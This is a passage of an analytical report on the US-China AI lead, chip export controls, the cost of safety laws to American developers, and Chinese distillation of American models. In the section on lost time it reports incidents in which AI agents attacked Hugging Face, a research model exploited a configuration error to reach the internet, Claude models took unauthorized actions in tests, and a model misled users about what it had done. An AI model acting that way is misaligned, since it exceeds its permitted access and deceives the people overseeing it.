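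Nearly all these calculations use public release dates, but the American companies often finish their best models well before releasing them. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. A writer for ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese labs tend to release their models sooner after finishing them, and so adds two months, a personal estimate, to the usual gap of six or seven. The right correction is the American delay between finishing and releasing a model minus the Chinese one, and outsiders don't know either delay well.

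Corrections to the gap can also easily use the wrong model. The forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* starts from the claim that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.6 within two months. A reply argues that the true gap was about six months because Anthropic already had Mythos in February. But the backward-looking gap depends on when Anthropic finished Opus 4.6. Mythos is a stronger model, so its date bears on how long China still has to go.

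Finally, people read one striking release as a trend. DeepSeek's R1 wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day in January 2025 and convinced many people that China had caught up. Nearly two years later, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months. The strong releases in 2026 do show some narrowing. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index, before it was rebuilt, fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 at the end of 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. By late November, though, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

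### Values to use for the lead

| | Lead | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 months | Epoch's average open-weight lag in 2026; AISI's separate hacking tasks; the bottom of the ECI range for Kimi K3 |
| Central | 7 months | Most public estimates for 2026 are near six months, plus one for unreleased American models |
| High | 9 months | Epoch's long-run average of seven months, plus ChinaTalk's two |

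These values are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move any of them by a month. The low value excludes results under four months because they come mainly from the Artificial Analysis index before it moved to private questions. Training to the test and unreleased American models both make the gap look smaller than it is. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune them for its tests, which would make the gap look larger, but this error is probably smaller.

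The three values describe late 2026. Someone judging a limit a year later should redo the calculation with the best Chinese model available then, using private tests if possible, and should not rely on results from the week of its release.

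## Counting China's shortage of AI chips

The usual explanation for the American lead of about seven months is that China is short of chips. Compute limits both how good a model a country can train and how many copies of it the country can run.

Training the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Developers need many more for the experiments they use to decide what to train. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for research rather than for training or running its public models. Once a model is finished, each copy uses chips for as long as it runs, so a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim thinks of these copies as virtual employees and considers their number America's real advantage.

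A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model a country can run more than it limits how good its best model is. Heim compares chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't make many units or try out many new designs. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent. If China put 10 percent of the world's chips into one project and the leading American company had 15 to 20 percent, the American advantage would shrink from 5 to 1 between the countries to at most 2 to 1 between the projects.

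### What each ratio counts

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about 3:1 to more than 100:1, mostly because people count different things.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the lowest estimate of the gap, counting 14.3 million American accelerators (chips built for AI) against 4.6 million Chinese ones. The count treats weak and strong chips alike, and CSIS notes that the gap in computing power is larger.

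The highest ratios compare chip production. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000. The American companies design their chips but have most of them made in Taiwan. China also buys, smuggles and rents American chips, so its companies can use far more compute than Chinese-made chips provide. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants tighter export controls, puts the American advantage at 50 to 100 times in production but only about 10 times in access.

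Access to chips is a better measure than their location, because a rented chip in Thailand can train a Chinese model as well as one in Shenzhen can. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts the US advantage in access at about 9 to 1. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts it between 9 and 12 to 1. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but that count doesn't show who was using them.

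Estimates for individual labs vary much more. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. His top figure is hard to reconcile with a national ratio of 9 to 1. If each Chinese lab had a hundredth of an American lab's compute, China would have to spread its chips over about eleven times as many labs as the United States, or use most of the chips for something else.

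| American advantage | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | Number of accelerators, whatever their power | CSIS |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading lab against another, 2026 | Parrack |
| 5 to 1 | Share of the world's advanced AI chips, 2024 | AI Futures Project |
| 6.4 to 1 | Share of compute capacity, 77 against 12 percent, early 2025 | RAND |
| 9 to 1, up to 12 to 1 | National compute, 2026 | Parrack; Institute for Progress; AI Frontiers |
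| 10 to 1, up to 100 to 1 | Leading labs, as one Chinese insider sees them | eWeek |
| 43 to 1, up to 111 to 1 | Computing power of the chips produced in 2026 | Hudson Institute |

The chart in Heim's commentary gives a ratio of 6.4 to 1, but he writes in the text that the United States has roughly ten times China's compute. The increase from 5 or 6 to 1 in the older estimates to 9 to 1 in the newer ones may therefore be partly due to a change of method.

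### Where China's chips come from

Huawei designs China's best AI chips, and SMIC is the main company trying to manufacture such chips in China. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, according to the Hudson Institute. Huawei also makes few of its best chips. An analysis that Anthropic cites, based on the two companies' own plans, puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

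SMIC can't buy the machines it would need to catch up. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* recounts that in 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep the most advanced of them from SMIC. SMIC can still get older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, because the controls on those don't cover all of China. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend them. China also can't yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its controls as loosely as it has so far, and in the late 2030s if it tightens them.

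Much of China's stockpile came from one failure of enforcement. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for a Chinese company that was secretly acting for Huawei. Heim estimated that they gave China as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s. Chinese firms had also stored a few years' supply of high-bandwidth memory, because news of the December 2024 restrictions had leaked that July.

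Smuggling is harder to measure. City Journal reports an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of China's AI training capacity in 2024, and at most 40 percent. Grunewald and Fist expected smuggling to become China's main source of AI compute. According to a projection in Astral Codex Ten, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much with it. Smuggling would then supply about two-thirds of China's new compute. In one case, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

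Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips abroad, because American export law covered chip sales but not remote use. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's best chips in Thailand. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict this. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the rule limits chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. In The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, the president of Tencent says the rule "sets everyone back in China." But if the rule covers only new sales, Chinese companies will still be able to rent the chips already in those data centres.

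The last source is licensed sales, on which the US government has repeatedly changed its policy. In April 2025 it banned Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to satisfy earlier rules, and four months later allowed it again for a 15 percent fee, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including a cap at half the quantity shipped to American customers, independent testing in the United States and a 25 percent tariff.

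Beijing then restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, although Chinese companies wanted more compute, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter.

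Renting was probably a much bigger business than licensed sales. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five or six times licensed sales at their latest rate. The comparison is rough, because some of the lost revenue would have come from data centres that also serve other customers, but it suggests that the rule on renting will matter more than the end of H200 shipments. The ratios of 9 and 10 to 1 predate the rule, so the American advantage should grow if the rule works.

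### Turning chips into months

The Institute for Progress says that America's roughly tenfold compute advantage enables a lead of about eight months. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling would add about 2.4 months. This calculation loosely pairs two estimates, and the institute cites only forthcoming work for the tenfold figure. Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that the same tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling.

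A simple calculation explains most of the difference. The compute in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Suppose a Chinese lab always has a tenth of the American leader's compute, and that it grows at the same rate. It can match the size of an American training run once growth has made up the factor of ten:

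**lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth)**

With a ratio of 10 and 4.2-fold annual growth, the lag is 19 months, in the middle of Alexander's range. But the Chinese lab can use today's methods instead of those from 19 months ago, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given quality. If they reduce it fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, effective compute grows 4.2 × 4, or about 17-fold, and the lag falls to 10 months. If they reduce it tenfold, which the Institute for Progress thinks possible, the lag is 7 months. The institute's estimate of eight months is between the two, so it is reasonable even without a published derivation.

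| Basis | Months per doubling | Lag at 10 to 1 | Lag at 3.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 2.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 to 7.2 | 12 to 24 | 7 to 13 |
| Growth in compute alone | 5.8 | 19 | 10 |
| Compute, and methods improving 4-fold a year | 2.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Compute, and methods improving 10-fold a year | 2.2 | 7 | 4 |

If Parrack's ratio for labs is right, the last column is the better guide to the best model, because a single lab has to train that model. The calculation assumes that new methods reach both countries at once. The lag is longer if they reach China late and shorter if Chinese labs can distil American models.

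Chips are one of the causes of the seven-month lead measured from the models, so adding the table's eight months for chips to those seven counts the same advantage twice. The conversion is useful for estimating how the lead would change if the compute ratio changed, though the change would take time, because companies have to install the chips and train new models on them.

### Whether China can do without American chips

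The main objection is that Chinese labs will make up for fewer chips with better methods. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot, a company of about 300 people, released Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported fresh doubts about whether export controls work. But if the White House is right about the chips in Thailand, Moonshot got around the controls, so K3 is poor evidence that a lab can manage without the chips.

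Anthropic adds that better methods multiply what labs can do with compute but can't replace it, since labs need compute to discover them. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate this limit with a model in which multiplying the number of top researchers by a thousand, with compute held constant, speeds up progress only 25-fold. An advantage of two to four times in human talent, the most the project thinks China could have, would therefore make little difference. The estimate could be far off. It also covers only the discovery of new methods, and a lab that is behind can often copy existing ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

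A lack of money also contributes to the shortage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that limited capital, as well as the export controls, holds back Chinese labs, particularly start-ups. The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and that the controls raised their cost of compute by 60 percent. Together, these estimates imply that Chinese companies could buy about a sixth as much compute as American companies. On these figures, they would still have had only a quarter as much without the controls. They might well have spent more if they could have bought freely, so this calculation probably understates the controls' effect.

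A second objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. American officials used this argument to defend the H200 sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they concluded that selling China a chip one generation behind the best could slow its drive for independence without giving up the American lead. The Institute for Progress replies that Chinese chipmakers lack machines rather than customers, and that Beijing will create demand for Huawei's chips whatever America sells. Anthropic points out that China launched its large chip programmes years before the controls.

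Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence on this. By holding up the H200s, it acted as if imports would weaken its chip industry, so the officials were probably right that they would. But it also showed that it won't let American sales have that effect, which defeats the purpose of the policy. Domestic chips matter little anyway for a safety limit that lasts a year or two, though they matter a good deal for one that runs into the 2030s.

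### Chip sales and safety rules as threats to the lead

Alexander's comparison of safety rules with chip sales can be converted into lead time. If each doubling of the compute advantage adds 2.4 to 7.2 months of lead, rules like SB 53, which reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold, shorten the lead by two to six days. Chip sales that reduce the advantage from tenfold to twofold shorten the lead by five and a half to seventeen months.

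The second figure is too high as a forecast for any one year, because the twofold ratio compares only the compute that each country would add in a year, and China would still have its much smaller stock from earlier years. But the difference is so large that correcting for this doesn't change the result.

The January policy was a smaller threat than the one Alexander described, but still a large one. The Institute for Progress estimated that it could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could produce itself in 2026. AI Frontiers put the maximum at 2 million. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that exports at the cap would raise China's processing power more than 250 percent above its projected level for 2026. This would cut the United States' national advantage from ninefold to about 2.6-fold. IAPS adds that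 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March. More than twice that many were waiting in Hong Kong in November.

In defence of sales, Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors, though his company also stood to earn billions. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." AI Frontiers takes a middle position. It objects that the January cap was tied to the number of H200s sold in America and did nothing to protect the ratio between the two countries' compute. It argues that a better policy would manage that ratio directly.

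Another reply is that a very large American lead would frighten Beijing into making chips its first priority, so it is safer to sell China some and keep the lead modest. Alexander answers that anyone who believes this can't also oppose safety rules because they might shrink the lead. He adds that people who say scarcity makes Chinese labs more efficient should welcome much stricter safety rules at home, since these would leave American labs short of compute too, but he finds that they don't.

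China received far fewer H200 chips than critics of the sales feared, mostly because of Beijing's own decisions. Beijing could change its mind, and Washington has reversed itself more than once since April 2025. Anyone who defends a multi-year safety limit by citing a ninefold compute advantage should therefore also calculate the lead that would remain if the sales resumed.

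## Estimating how much a safety limit slows American developers

The formula for the remaining lead subtracts the delay that a limit imposes on American developers. That delay depends almost entirely on the kind of limit, so it helps to fix one example of each of the four kinds of slowing:

- A: Developers must test their models for dangerous abilities, publish their safety policies and report incidents, at a cost of about 1 percent of their training compute.
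- B: Developers must keep each finished model from the public for six months longer than they would have chosen to.
- C: Developers may use only half as much compute for research as they otherwise would. They can use the rest to serve customers.
- D: Developers must stop training frontier models, with no date for starting again.

Real proposals often combine these. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited figures on how they use their compute, and then cut to 15 percent the share used to make models more capable. The first part resembles A and the second is a harsher version of C, so assessing the proposal requires two estimates.

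### Limit A: testing and disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the closest real laws to A. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander bases his $25 million estimate for testing on the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test public models for dangerous abilities. He puts those budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year, and adds more because a company would pay higher salaries. In 2025 he guessed that OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, which makes testing at most a thousandth of the total. His 1 percent estimate is ten times that because people at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay.

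The second 1 percent, for later requests, would cover outside audits and chips that report their location. If training costs rise by 2 percent and the budget stays the same, the developer trains a model about 2 percent smaller, which is how he gets from 10 to 9.8 (10 ÷ 1.02). Under the existing laws alone, the figure would be 9.9.

The testing budget hardly affects this result, because nine-tenths of the 1 percent comes from the multiplier the insiders suggested. They were guessing about laws that had not yet taken effect.

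To turn the loss into time, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that a sixteenfold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months, well within the range of rates from the chip counts. The delay is then:

**delay in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute without the limit ÷ compute with it)**

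Losing 1 percent of compute is a loss of 0.0145 doublings, which comes to 0.047 months, or about a day and a half.

He also considers the possibility that his estimate is off by a factor of ten. A rule that added 10 percent to training costs would delay a developer by about two weeks, which is still short compared with a seven-month lead. Ten such rules together would delay the developer by about four and a half months, which would make the China objection a serious one.

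The laws in force are light. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, places extra duties on those with revenue above $500 million, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Clifford Chance (2025). Its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have added safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down completely, and fines set as a share of computing costs, according to ZwillGen. New York's final text moved closer to California's and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Even a $3 million fine is about 0.01 percent of the cost of a $25 billion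 training run.

In January, before the bill's text was final, the law firm Burgher Gray (2026) objected that the RAISE Act might burden American developers while leaving foreign ones "effectively untouched". It also objected that the bill counted any model distilled for more than $5 million as a frontier model, which would cover startups far from the frontier. The final law seems to have fixed the second problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, far more than $5 million would buy. The law covers any developer above the threshold that makes its models available in New York, so it could apply to a Chinese company. New York would probably struggle to enforce it in China, so the first objection stands, but the burden at issue is a delay of a day and a half.

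### Limits B, C and D

A release hold has almost no effect on research, so ChinaTalk does not call it pacing. It could still slow research a little, because revenue pays for chips. ChinaTalk expects a hold or a cap to cost American labs some revenue, though it doubts that all of the money would go to Chinese labs. If the lost sales eventually left a developer with a tenth less compute, the formula gives an added delay of about two weeks.

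Limit C removes one doubling of research compute, which amounts to a delay of 3.25 months. The choice of conversion rate matters much more here than for limit A. The delay would be 2.2 months at the lowest rate from the chip counts and 7.2 months at the highest.

How long the cap lasts may matter even more. The formula treats the halving as a one-time loss, after which research compute grows as fast as before. Parrack instead estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute of another does research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for a halving, research runs at about 70 percent of full speed for as long as the cap lasts and loses 3.6 months every year. The two methods nearly agree about the first year, but over three years the formula gives a loss of 3.25 months and Parrack's estimate implies almost eleven. So 3.25 months is a reasonable figure for a cap that lasts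 about a year but may be a large underestimate for a longer one.

Larsen and Dean's proposal offers a useful check on the formula. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on making models more capable from 64 percent to 15 percent. That removes just over two doublings, which the formula converts to a delay of about seven months. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate a year, though they say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. Their estimate is also for the delay to an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress once AI systems do most of the research, which is not what the formula measures. A cap could delay that by more than the formula suggests because slower research also produces weaker AI researchers.

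A cap on research can even increase developers' revenue by freeing compute to serve customers. In a second example from Larsen and Dean, research on capabilities falls to 19 percent of compute, and the share serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. C therefore reduces developers' research but perhaps not their sales, whereas B reduces their sales and has little effect on research.

Limit D is the simplest to convert, because a month without training loses about a month.

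| Limit | Delay to American research | Delay to public models |
|---|---|---|
| A: testing and disclosure | About 1.5 days (range 1 to 3) | About the same |
| B: six-month release hold | Close to zero, apart from the effect of lost revenue | 6 months |
| C: research compute halved | 3.25 months over the first year (range 2.2 to 7.2) | About the same |
| D: open-ended halt | 1 month for every month it lasts | The same, after any finished models have come out |

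### Costs that don't show up as compute

The conversion assumes that a developer is short of money and chips, but sometimes it is short of people. After Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also assigned safeguard work to researchers who normally train base models, and product teams stopped developing new features. A safety law that occupied the same people would slow the company even if it required no extra chips. Alexander's insiders included staff in their 1 percent figure, but a company can't hire experienced researchers as quickly as it can buy computing time.

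The delay caused by legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* predicts a patchwork of state laws unless Congress acts. A developer that isn't sure whether a release complies with all of them may wait, and that could easily delay the release more than the testing does. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's law also gives a new office the power to write further rules, so the law's text alone isn't enough to estimate how much it will slow developers after it takes effect in January 2027.

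The think tank AEI warns that AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy, but calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". Its writer instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed. The experiment is reasonable, and it suggests that there is little hard evidence on these costs.

Most of those billions would probably fall on companies that use AI, which is where Alexander thinks regulation could really hurt America against China. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. As he describes it, any school, hospital or business that uses AI to make decisions must assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. Small organisations might give up on AI. He thinks China's best chance is to put slightly weaker models to work in factories, schools and drones sooner than America does.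 SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers, and the RAISE Act expressly excludes companies that only use or deploy other people's models. The formula measures lost months of research, so it isn't useful for a law like Colorado's, which slows adoption instead.

### The time developers lose without a limit

These estimates compare development under each limit with development at full speed, and assume that developers without a limit would lose no time. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that OpenAI lost "weeks to months" in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. He says a steadier pace might be no slower overall if it avoided such setbacks.

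There is good evidence that a safety limit can delay a developer by weeks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training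 after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October.

The evidence that a safety limit delays developers by months comes mostly from the cancelled release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in testing the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued tasks without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the company hopes to reuse the base model, so it probably lost the later training and some sales, but not the whole model. The summer pauses were also partial, since smaller training runs continued.

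Part of the delay shouldn't count. On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on the earlier GPT-6 Astra because its safety framework required stronger safeguards for a model that might be highly capable at hacking. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That delay resulted from a safety limit, though one that OpenAI had set for itself.

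A full two-week pause delays developers about ten times as long as limit A. A testing law with a one-in-ten chance of preventing such a pause would therefore save about as much time as it took. Alexander suggests it could save more, because governments tend to overreact after a disaster, and a light rule that made one less likely might prevent a much heavier rule later. But SB 53, in force since January, did not prevent the July attack. Before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor all the training runs in which models used tools. Stronger isolation and monitoring, which it added afterwards, would have been more likely to help than publishing a safety policy. The lost weeks therefore support security requirements more than disclosure laws.

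They are weaker evidence for limit C. A cap would speed developers up overall only if it prevented more than three months of setbacks, and OpenAI's documented pauses add up to perhaps one month. A milder cap might cause no net delay if developers used the extra time to secure their systems.

One company's delay also differs from the country's, because its competitors can keep advancing, whereas a law slows all American developers together. In late November Anthropic, not OpenAI, had the leading public model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Competition gave less protection against delay than usual in August, though, because Anthropic had also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026).

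### Using the cost of the wrong limit

People who oppose a limit often mistakenly judge it by the delay D would cause, as Johnson did when he answered a call for pacing by rejecting a moratorium. David Sacks makes a subtler version of the mistake. 80,000 Hours quotes him saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Even if every month counts, it would take about twenty laws like A to cause a month's delay. The usual sign of this mistake is a figure for the lead without one for the delay the limit would cause.

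Supporters of limits make the opposite mistake when they cite the short delay from A to defend something stricter. By the formula, C causes about seventy times as much delay as A. Alexander avoids this mistake, and says that safety rules may someday slow American AI substantially, making the worry about China relevant. But even his 1 percent estimate for the next round of requests looks less reliable than it did in 2025. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitors. If a law required this monitoring and it added 20 percent to a developer's entire compute bill, the delay would be about 26 days, or eighteen times that of A. The actual delay would be shorter, because much of a developer's compute goes to work that needs no such monitoring.

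Anyone who cites "1 percent" should therefore give the law it refers to and the date of the estimate. A later legislature could restore the audits and shutdown duties that California dropped from SB 1047, and the old estimate would not account for them.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend measures to adopt now, each of which must impose little burden or be clearly useful even if the danger from automated AI research never appears. They treat pacing as a separate decision, for use only after AI research passes a threshold of severe risk, and they say they are not certain that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

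## Estimating how much Chinese progress depends on American progress

The last term in the formula for the remaining lead is the delay a limit causes in China. Its size depends on how much of China's progress comes from fast following.

### How a follower learns from a leader

ChinaTalk compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding close behind the leader, sheltered from the wind. Distillation is the best documented of several ways these labs benefit from following American ones.

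CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes four ways a lab can use a stronger model to train its own through distillation. The stronger model can write new training examples, reveal its reasoning steps, clean faulty data, and grade the answers of the model in training. Grading matters more as tasks get harder. Almost any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another language.

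Methods spread through papers, gossip and guesses about what a rival did. Epoch AI notes that several labs followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less compute. Knowing that a breakthrough is possible can be enough for other labs to put serious effort into repeating it, which Epoch calls a "four minute mile" effect.

Training materials also get cheaper. Leading labs pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, which are simulated tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. According to ChinaTalk, vendors often sell the same materials more widely and for far less some months later. If a lab can wait and pay a tenth of the price, it can spend the savings on something else.

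Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge both from the United States to China and from China to the United States. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch adjusts for purchasing power. Epoch guesses that this pay gap is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay.

Theft could transfer more at once than any other channel. A lab that stole a model's weights could run the model immediately if it had the chips, and could learn from it without restrictions. CNAS lists industrial espionage, distillation and getting more chips among the ways China tries to overcome its shortage of compute. It adds that American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes to protect their weights. An American slowdown would make a theft worse, since the stolen model would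 stay near the frontier for longer. But a single theft could remove most of the lead however fast American labs were going, so better lab security probably protects the lead more than a few extra weeks of research do.

Epoch doubts that copying methods alone can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a new training run, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, and Z.ai still spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from having to find out what works. American labs can also copy Chinese methods, especially from open models.

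### What Anthropic says the Chinese labs took

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its later accusations involved much larger numbers. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a June letter about six weeks of activity by Alibaba. ChinaTalk and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* give figures from September.

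| Anthropic's disclosure | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | 23 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap, and some of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but it gave specific grounds for its February accusations, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

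The three American security agencies that accused Chinese companies in September went further. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The advisory contains some errors, or at least loose wording. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1, so it could only have helped with later versions.

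The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a lab learned. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used to train R1, and concludes that each lab's share was orders of magnitude larger. But the shares were very unequal, and DeepSeek had less than 1 percent of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, that is about 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. On these figures, "core" fits MiniMax much better than DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies.

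The best evidence that new American models matter is how the Chinese labs behaved. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in July, so Moonshot must have added that data late in training. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December to August, mentions one case of illicit distillation from its most capable class of models.

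### How many months distillation is worth

Outsiders can't directly measure how much distillation helps Chinese models. According to CNAS, they would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Test results are ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because coding skill is easier to distil, or perhaps because Chinese labs care more about coding.

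The most useful estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, as reported by ChinaTalk. It assumes that a sixteenfold compute advantage gives the United States a 13-month lead, the same assumption used to calculate the delay for limit A. The sixteenfold figure counts the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, and the 13-month figure is based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. From scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, the institute then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for Chinese labs.

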